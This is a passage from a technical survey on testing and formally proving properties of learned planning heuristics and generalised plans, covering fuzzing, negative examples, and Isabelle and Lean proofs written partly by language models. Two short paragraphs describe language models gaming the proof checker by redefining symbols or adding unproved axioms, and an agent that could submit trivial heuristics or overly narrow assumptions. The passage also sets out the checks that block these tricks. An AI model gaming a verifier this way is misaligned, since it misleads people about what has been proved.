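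Comparing related tasks can also reveal a suboptimal plan. Suppose a second Miconic task is identical to the one with Ann and Ben, except that Ann has already arrived. Removing Ann's boarding and leaving from any plan for the first task gives a plan for the second, so the second needs at least two fewer actions. If a planner returns seven actions for the first and six for the second, the second plan is at least one action too long. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives such relations automatically from the task description. Its tests found bugs much faster than tests based on search. The paper tested policies, but the comparison needs only plan costs, so it would also work for A\* with a doubtful heuristic.

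Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues later steered the random walks by the shape of the policy's path (*New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, 2024). One version looks for detours by comparing the cost of each part of the path with an estimate of the lowest-cost route between its ends. They tested ASNets policies on about 29,700 states across 12 domains. Multiplying their published percentages by the number of states in each domain gives about 17,700 confirmed bugs with the detour version and 13,100 with unsteered walks. In the Elevator domain, the detour version confirmed about 4,900 bugs among 5,280 states.

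These totals include both failures to reach the goal and suboptimal plans. They may miss some bugs, because the tests cannot confirm every one. But they also count a single bad decision many times, since every state from which the policy later makes that decision counts as a bug.

Pereira and colleagues ran their heuristics only from the initial states of the given tasks. Random walks could therefore reveal faults that their training check and test runs could not.

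### Tasks that a plan should not solve

All these tests look for tasks that a program should solve but doesn't. A *negative example* is a task that a generalised plan should not solve. Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2020), in *Generalized Planning with Positive and Negative Examples*, introduce the idea with a robot that has to paint every other cell of a corridor, starting with the first. There are three candidate plans, all built from the same sequence of painting a cell and moving on two cells:

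- Plan A carries out the sequence once.
- Plan B repeats it any number of times, including zero.
- Plan C repeats it at least once.

Plans A, B and C all solve a corridor with two cells. A corridor with six cells rules out plan A, which stops too early. Making the corridor longer would not separate plans B and C. The negative example is a corridor with one cell, where the robot is already in its final position and no cell needs paint. Plan B solves this example by doing nothing, which rules it out and leaves only plan C.

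A negative example is still a solvable task. For a program that should reverse lists, one negative example asks it to turn 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 into 6, 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. The right swaps can produce that list, but a program that produces it is not reversing lists.

To confirm that a program fails on a negative example, the test has to detect three outcomes: the program ends without reaching the goal, attempts an unavailable action, or runs forever. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues detect the last case by storing a copy of the program's state and checking whether that state recurs. They also found that negative examples sped up the search for a plan in several domains.

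Negative examples help when the positive examples leave the intended behaviour unclear. They help less with a direct heuristic, because each planning task includes its own goal and any valid plan is acceptable.

### What an empty search adds

In the ball-carrying domain Gripper, Eisenhut and colleagues tested an ASNets policy on about 2,970 states and found no bugs. They presume the policy is optimal. When they tested a graph neural network in the same domain, between 21% and 26% of about 990 states were bugs, depending on the steering. The test can evidently find bugs in Gripper, so finding none in the ASNets policy is more convincing.

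However, the 2,970 states are not independent. They come from only 35 tasks. Walks have at most five steps and pools hold up to 100 states, so the average state in a full pool is only about 13 random actions from its task's initial state. The zero-failure bound for 2,970 independent passes would therefore be far too optimistic, and the result provides no evidence about larger tasks.

A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence if the search was poor. Suppose a tester draws ten independent states from one of the Blocksworld pools. In the pool from uniform walks, where 8.5% of states expose a failure, all ten would miss the policy's failures 41% of the time. In the pool from steered walks, where the rate is 64.4%, this would happen about 0.003% of the time. More elaborate steering does not always help. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) re-examined a testing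 tool that favours unfamiliar behaviour and found that a version without this guidance did better in most cases.

A tester can measure how well a search finds faults by planting a known one. For example, the Blocksworld program that recognises deadlocks of up to 14 blocks could serve as a test case, because it fails only on tasks with at least 30 blocks. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

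One more pass usually changes little. After 90 passes on independent tasks, for example, a 91st lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.27% to 3.24%. A single counterexample proves that the heuristic is not direct on the whole domain, and anyone can confirm it with a few calculations. Confirming the stuck state in Blocksworld task 74 requires only the heuristic values of that state and its 13 successors. Researchers can also add the task containing the counterexample to the training set, so that later programs have to pass it, but they then need new tasks to test the repaired program.

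## Proofs that cover every task of a domain

A proof can cover tasks that nobody has generated, because it holds for an arbitrary state and doesn't require examining states one by one. The three-case argument for a Miconic heuristic in an earlier section was an informal proof of this kind. Researchers first wrote such proofs for learned heuristics by hand, then with proof-checking software, and in 2026 they had language models write them.

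### Learned weights and a proof by hand

Francès and colleagues learn heuristics that are weighted sums of features. Most features count the objects with some logical property, such as the passengers in the lift, and a few measure distances. Their program lists all features up to a chosen complexity, between 330 and 2,105 per domain. It then generates the reachable states of 8 to 12 small training tasks and looks for weights that make the heuristic descending and dead-end avoiding on those states, the two conditions from the first section. They require an improving successor to lower the heuristic value by at least 1.

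These conditions form a mixed integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each step between states has a yes-or-no variable that can be "yes" only if the step lowers the value by at least 1, and each alive state needs at least one "yes". The solver picks the solution with the simplest features, since these are the most likely to generalise. To save time, it starts with about a hundred sampled states and adds others only if the current heuristic fails on them. This loop never took more than three rounds.

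The solver guarantees both conditions only on the training tasks. For Gripper, Miconic and Spanner, Francès and colleagues report that they could prove by hand that the learned heuristics work on every task. Their technical report prints full proofs for heuristics that they designed themselves, including one for Blocksworld. In the proof by Francès and colleagues, a block is well-placed if it and all the blocks below it are where the goal requires. The heuristic starts at 0 and subtracts:

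- 4 for each well-placed block,
- 2 for each block on the table,
- 1 if the arm holds a block,
- another 2 if the held block's target is ready, meaning well-placed and clear.

The proof names an improving action for every possible situation.

| Situation | Action | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| The arm holds a block whose target is ready | stack it there | −4 + 1 + 2 = −1 |
| The arm holds a block that belongs on the table | put it on the table | −4 + 1 − 2 = −5 |
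| The arm holds any other block | put it on the table | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| The arm is empty and a misplaced block is at the top of a pile | lift it | −1 or less |
| The arm is empty and every misplaced block stands alone on the table | lift one whose target is ready | −1 + 2 − 2 = −1 |

For the last row, we must show that some target is ready. If no other misplaced block has a lower position in its goal tower than a given misplaced block, the block it belongs on is well-placed. That target is also clear, because any other block on it would be misplaced, and all the misplaced blocks stand alone on the table. If none of the five situations applies, no block is misplaced and the state is a goal.

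Blocksworld has no dead ends, so this heuristic is direct on every Blocksworld task. Its values along the six-action plan for the swap task are −12, −13, −14, −17, −18, −19 and −20. The heuristic rewards putting a block on the table whenever the block's target is not ready, so, unlike Gemini's final program, it does not search for cycles. It also handles the circle of 15 towers from an earlier section, where lifting any upper block lowers the value by 1. With *n* blocks, all values lie between −6*n* and 0, so hill climbing needs at most 6*n* actions, or 2,928 for the largest test task, which has 488 blocks.

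The learner could not have found this heuristic, because one of its features is so complex that the learner would have had to consider about two million candidates.

A proof can also show where a property stops holding. In VisitAll, a robot has to visit every location on a map. The heuristic of Francès and colleagues is *k* times the number of unvisited locations, plus the distance to the nearest one. Visiting a neighbouring location lowers the first term by *k* but may raise the second. If no two locations are more than *k* steps apart, the distance rises by at most *k* − 1, so the total falls, but on a larger map it may not. With *k* = 3, suppose the robot is next to an unvisited location and the nearest other unvisited location is five steps beyond that. Visiting the neighbour changes the value by −3 + 4 = 1, and every other move takes the robot away from it, so no move lowers the value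 and hill climbing gets stuck. The learned heuristic has the same limit, set by the largest distance in its training tasks.

### The Miconic proof in Isabelle

Writing proofs by hand is tedious, and small mistakes are easy to miss. The Gripper proof in the technical report contains the false statement that picking up a ball increases the number of balls outside the target room, although the arithmetic correctly uses a decrease. The mistake is harmless, but a proof checker would have rejected the step.

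In 2022, Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa, in *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics*, used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL for this purpose. A person supplies the main steps, and the software fills in details and checks the whole argument. Their Miconic heuristic gives each passenger a number and adds these up:

| Passenger | Number |
|---|---|
| waiting on a floor where the lift is not | 5 |
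| waiting on the lift's floor | 4 |
| in the lift, away from the destination | 3 |
| in the lift, at the destination | 2 |
| served | 1 |

They first prove a general theorem, which takes about 500 lines. An action lowers such a sum if the heuristic has finitely many groups, lists none of them twice, and puts no object in two groups at once, and if the action meets three conditions: no object enters the groups from outside, none moves to a worse group, and at least one moves to a better group. The proof for Miconic then has five steps:

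1. The software translates the domain and the heuristic into Isabelle and proves that the groups do not overlap.
2. It divides the alive states into cases according to which groups are empty.
3. In each case, the user names an action that should lower the value.
4. The user proves that this action is available, and an automated method proves that it moves passengers only in the right direction.
5. The user combines the cases into a proof that every alive state has an improving successor.

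The order of the cases matters. If the lift leaves while somebody on its floor could still board, that passenger's number rises from 4 to 5. The proof can avoid this by first dealing with the states where somebody can board or get off. In the remaining states, moving the lift to a floor where somebody needs it raises no passenger's number.

Abdulaziz and colleagues use the term *domain assumptions* for conditions that every task must meet but that the planning language does not enforce, for example that the lift starts on exactly one floor. They also use ten *invariants*, properties that should hold in every reachable state. Proving an invariant requires showing that it holds initially and that every action preserves it. They omitted these proofs for all ten invariants because they expected them to be easy.

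One of the ten invariants, that a served passenger is never in the lift, seems to be false. As the paper describes the boarding action, a passenger can board whenever the lift is on the floor where the trip began, even after being served. This would not affect the heuristic itself, which gives served passengers the number 1 wherever they are. But Isabelle can derive anything from a false assumption, so a proof that relies on this invariant would not establish the result.

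### Where an abstraction is sound

*Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Bonet, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2019) derives the domain assumptions a proof requires from the domain description, so a person does not have to guess them. The method starts from an *abstraction*, which replaces each state with a few features. For example, to clear a block A, it is enough to know the number *n* of blocks above A. The abstraction has one action, which is available when *n* is above zero and lowers *n*. A plan that repeats this action until *n* is zero clears A.

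The plan works on a real task only if the abstraction is *sound* there. In this example, every reachable state with a block above A must have a real action that lowers *n*. Learning the abstraction from a few small tasks does not guarantee that it is sound on others. Bonet and colleagues therefore derive logical formulas that, if true, guarantee that a suitable action exists. One formula for Blocksworld requires every tower to end in a clear block.

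The planning language allows a task that lists both "b1 is on b2" and "b2 is on b1". Neither block in this circular tower is clear, so the arm can't lift either one. The formula excludes such tasks.

Bonet and colleagues left open how to check that the formulas hold in all reachable states. According to Stein and colleagues, Cui, Kuang and Liu (2023) later automated soundness proofs, but only for simple cases: clearing one block, the Gripper domain, and Logistics with a single vehicle.

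### Writing the heuristic and the proof together

In *LeanPlan*, a language model writes both the heuristic and its proof without human help. Pereira and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent, which can edit files and run programs. The agent writes in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A Lean theorem can refer directly to the program that the planner runs, so the planner uses the same heuristic that was verified. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every proof.

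For each domain, the agent receives a Lean translation of the domain, the training tasks and a library of general theorems. It has to prove goal awareness and consistency, the two properties from the first section, for every reachable state. Every action costs 1 in these domains, so consistency means that no action lowers the heuristic's value by more than 1. Admissibility then follows from a shared theorem, and another guarantees that any plan A\* returns has the lowest possible cost.

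For Miconic, the agent wrote the heuristic from the first section: 2 × waiting + riding + needed floors, not counting the lift's current floor. The proof of consistency covers the three kinds of action:

- **Moving the lift** leaves both passenger counts unchanged. The floor it reaches may drop out of the count of needed floors, and the floor it leaves may enter that count. The value falls by at most 1.
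- **Boarding** turns a waiting passenger into a riding one, so 2 is replaced by 1. It happens on the current floor, which is not in the count of needed floors, and the passenger's destination stays in the count if it was there before. The value falls by exactly 1.
- **Leaving** removes a riding passenger, again on a floor outside the count. The value falls by exactly 1.

In a goal state nobody is waiting or riding, so no floor is needed and the value is 0. The arithmetic for boarding is a short Lean theorem that covers any number of passengers: for all whole numbers *w* and *r*, 2(*w* + 1) + *r* = 1 + 2*w* + (*r* + 1). Most of the work is in proving that the program's counts change this way after each action.

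The proof also needs domain assumptions, for instance that each passenger starts on at most one floor. Suppose a faulty task lists both floor 1 and floor 3 as Ann's starting floor. She wants to go to floor 2, and the lift is at floor 0. The formula gives 2 for Ann and 3 for the needed floors, a total of 5. This is an overestimate, because the lift can go to floor 1, pick her up, go to floor 2 and let her out in four actions.

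LeanPlan therefore turns the assumptions into a test and runs it on each new task before searching. If a task fails the test, the planner does not use the heuristic. The agent chooses the assumptions and could make its work easy by choosing very restrictive ones, so every training task must satisfy them.

Some heuristics also use tables of distances. Proving a shortest-path program correct would take extra work, so the planner checks each finished table for the properties the proof requires, such as that no single move shortens a distance by more than 1. If a table fails, the planner replaces it with zeros, which give less guidance but never overestimate.

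The agent can also run a command that searches reachable states for a violation of either property. This is the same kind of test as the training check, and it takes little computation. If it finds a violation, no proof exists for the current heuristic, so the agent can revise the program before spending time on a proof.

When the agent stops, a separate program rebuilds everything. It rejects the result if the files contain new axioms or any of the Lean commands that skip a proof. It also requires that A\* with the heuristic solves at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expands fewer states on the tasks both solve. Without this requirement, the agent could submit a heuristic that always returns 0, which is trivial to prove admissible but gives the search no guidance.

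### How well the proved heuristics worked

The agent produced a heuristic and an accepted proof in all 13 domains: the ten from the 2023 competition and three new ones. It tried about ten versions per domain and took 70 minutes on average, at a cost of US$17.30. Pereira and colleagues ran it only once per domain, so the result does not show how reliably it would succeed on repeated runs. Even if the domains were a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%.

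The three new domains were not public before the experiments, so the model's training data could not have contained heuristics or proofs for them. One of them, Orrery, has coupled wheels, and each action turns one wheel forward by one mark and another back by one. The heuristic adds up how far each wheel is from its target and halves the sum, rounding up. An action moves two wheels by one mark each, so it lowers the sum by at most 2 and the heuristic by at most 1.

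The planners had five minutes of processor time per task. The first row of the table follows by subtraction.

| Test tasks | Number | LeanPlan | Scorpion |
|---|---|---|---|
| competition, no larger than the training tasks | 305 | 228 | 208 |
| competition, larger than every training task | 595 | 53 | 13 |
| competition, total | 900 | 281 | 221 |
| new domains | 270 | 67 | 51 |
| all | 1,170 | 348 | 272 |

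LeanPlan solved 53 tasks larger than the training tasks, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that the heuristics remain effective far outside the training distribution. However, most of the 53 come from a single domain, Spanner. LeanPlan solved 72 of the 90 Spanner tasks. Only 30 of the 90 are easy, so at least 42 of the solved tasks were medium or hard, and these are all larger than the training tasks. The other nine domains together therefore account for at most 11 of the 53. Scorpion solved 30 Spanner tasks, probably the easy ones, in which case all 13 of the larger tasks it solved came from other domains. Outside Spanner, LeanPlan therefore probably solved no more of the larger tasks than Scorpion did.

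The Spanner heuristic does well because it detects dead ends early. It returns infinity as soon as the loose nuts outnumber the usable spanners that the man carries or can still reach. In the small Spanner example from the section on the training check, the man walks past the first of the two spanners he needs. This heuristic detects the mistake after that first step, while the search for a stuck state detects it only at the gate.

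A proof of admissibility does not guarantee fast search. In Miconic, the heuristic is proved consistent for any number of passengers, but A\* solved only 37 of the 90 tasks with it. Hill climbing with the checked but unproved programs solved all 90, because it accepts any plan, whereas A\* has to make sure its plan is optimal.

### Proofs that a generalised plan is complete

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* uses Lean and the same language model for programs that need no search. Stein and colleagues earlier tested generalised plans on sample tasks, then read the code to decide whether it worked on every other task. In this paper they replace that reading with a machine-checked proof that the program is *complete*, meaning it returns a valid plan for every task that meets stated constraints.

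They begin with pseudocode strategies from their earlier work and correct them where necessary. The model turns each strategy into a Lean program and revises it until it solves six small tasks, which took at most one revision in any of the 13 domains. The model then has to prove a theorem, whose wording is fixed, that for every valid initial state and goal, each action in the program's plan can be applied when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal.

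The Spanner program collects every spanner on the way to the gate and then tightens the nuts one by one. To prove it complete, one has to show that the man always finds the next location, that he carries all the usable spanners when he arrives, and that he never runs out of them while tightening. The first step depends on the path having no loops, and the last on there being at least as many spanners as nuts. If the specification omitted either constraint, the theorem would be false.

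A person writes these constraints and the invariants for each domain. Unlike in the Isabelle work, the model must prove that every action preserves the invariants.

In seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof at once and repaired it after error messages from Lean. In the other six, it replied that a complete proof was too complex to give at once. Stein and colleagues then asked for a sketch listing the intermediate results, which the model proved and repaired one at a time. This succeeded in five of the six: Blocksworld, Goldminer, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. The Rovers proof took 45 exchanges with the model and about 54 minutes. Rovers is also the only one of the 13 domains for which the researchers had not already proved a plan complete by hand.

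In the thirteenth domain, Transport, the model found no proof. The program may still be complete, since the researchers had proved by hand that an earlier Transport program was complete. Without a proof, the evidence for the new program comes from testing. It solved all 60 of the easy and medium competition tasks, which by the zero-failure bound limits its failure rate on such tasks to about 4.9%. The researchers did not report results for the hard tasks, whose trucks hold ten packages instead of two or four.

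Language models sometimes make Lean accept a file without proving the intended result, for example by redefining a symbol in the theorem or adding an unproved axiom. Stein and colleagues therefore compare the final theorem with the required wording, reject code that changes how Lean reads later lines, and inspect the axioms. They then rebuild the file from scratch and run a separate checker on it.

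### What the proofs leave open

A proof covers only the tasks that meet its assumptions. In Cisterns, one of LeanPlan's new domains, hoses connect tanks of water, and each action moves one unit from a fuller tank to an emptier one. Three of the 90 test tasks did not meet the domain assumptions, which happened in no other domain. Scorpion solved one of the three, and no planner in the comparison solved the other two.

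The assumptions had accepted all 20 Cisterns training tasks, as required. Pereira and colleagues suggest that more varied training tasks might have forced the agent to find a heuristic that also covered the three. The choice of training tasks therefore still matters when there is a proof, because it can affect how many tasks the theorem applies to, though it can't make the theorem false. Users can also see when the assumptions refuse a task, unlike when a heuristic overestimates.

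Constraints can also go wrong by contradicting each other. No task is then valid, so a theorem about all valid tasks is true of any program. LeanPlan rules this out by requiring the training tasks to satisfy its assumptions. In Stein and colleagues' system, whoever writes the constraints has to make sure that real tasks satisfy them.

Explicit assumptions also exposed a mistake in the competition's data. One Floortile training task lists a tile as clear even though a robot is standing on it, so a second robot can move onto the same tile. This violates LeanPlan's assumption that an occupied tile is not clear. The training check would have searched this task like any other, because it tests only for stuck states. Pereira and colleagues reported the mistake, and the organisers corrected the task.

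Lean's kernel checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, but it can't check that the definitions match the planning language. For example, an action that drives a truck from a town to the same town both deletes and adds the fact that the truck is there. LeanPlan deletes facts before adding them, so the truck stays in the town. If a translation used the opposite order, the truck would end up with no location, and every proof about the translation would describe a different domain.

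LeanPlan's guarantee depends on parts that the proofs don't cover: these definitions, the program that reads the task files, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. Tests can provide some evidence about these parts. An independent plan checker accepted every plan in the experiments, and whenever several planners solved the same task, their plans had equal costs. Neither test would detect a domain description that models the real system poorly.

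LeanPlan also does not certify that a task has no plan. Heuristics in Lean return whole numbers, so the planner uses 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, in place of infinity. When it discards a state with that value, the proof shows only that no plan from that state costs less than 2⁴⁰. If the search ends without a plan, LeanPlan therefore reports only that it found none.

### Whether directness has been proved

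Language models have written programs with machine-checked proofs of admissibility and completeness, but neither kind of proof establishes that a heuristic is direct. As the first section showed, LeanPlan's Miconic heuristic gets stuck on the task with Ann and Ben. In their paper on the repair loop, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp leave proofs of directness to future work. Pereira and colleagues describe the Isabelle proof for Miconic as the earlier result closest to LeanPlan, but the heuristic in that proof did not come from a language model.

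In one sense, the completeness proofs already provide direct heuristics. A heuristic could run one of Stein and colleagues' programs on the initial state, remove any loops from the resulting plan and compute its values from that plan by the construction in the section on the training check. It would be direct on every valid task in 12 domains, but pointless, because the planner would already have a plan before the search began.

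A useful result would be a proof for a heuristic that estimates distances without first solving the task, like the programs from the repair loop. Such a proof does not have to mention solvability. It is enough to find a property of states that meets three conditions:

1. The initial state has the property.
2. Every non-goal state with the property has an improving successor.
3. Every improving successor of such a state also has the property.

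Every wet state then has the property, so the heuristic is direct. For the Spanner heuristic of Francès and colleagues, a suitable property is that no spanner is behind the man and he carries or can still reach at least as many usable spanners as there are loose nuts. Walking past a spanner raises the heuristic value, so no improving move leaves one behind. Tightening a nut uses up one spanner and removes one loose nut, so enough spanners remain.

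The second condition makes these proofs different from LeanPlan's. To prove consistency, the agent has to show that no action lowers the value too much, whereas to prove directness it has to find, for every possible state, an action that lowers the value, as the user of Isabelle did for each case in Miconic. With Gemini's final Blocksworld program, the right action may depend on a cycle that runs through the whole task, so a proof would have to show why breaking that cycle always helps.

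No proof can succeed for a heuristic that is not direct. One of the 30 programs from the repair loop got stuck on a Floortile test task, so a proof for it would need domain assumptions that exclude that task.
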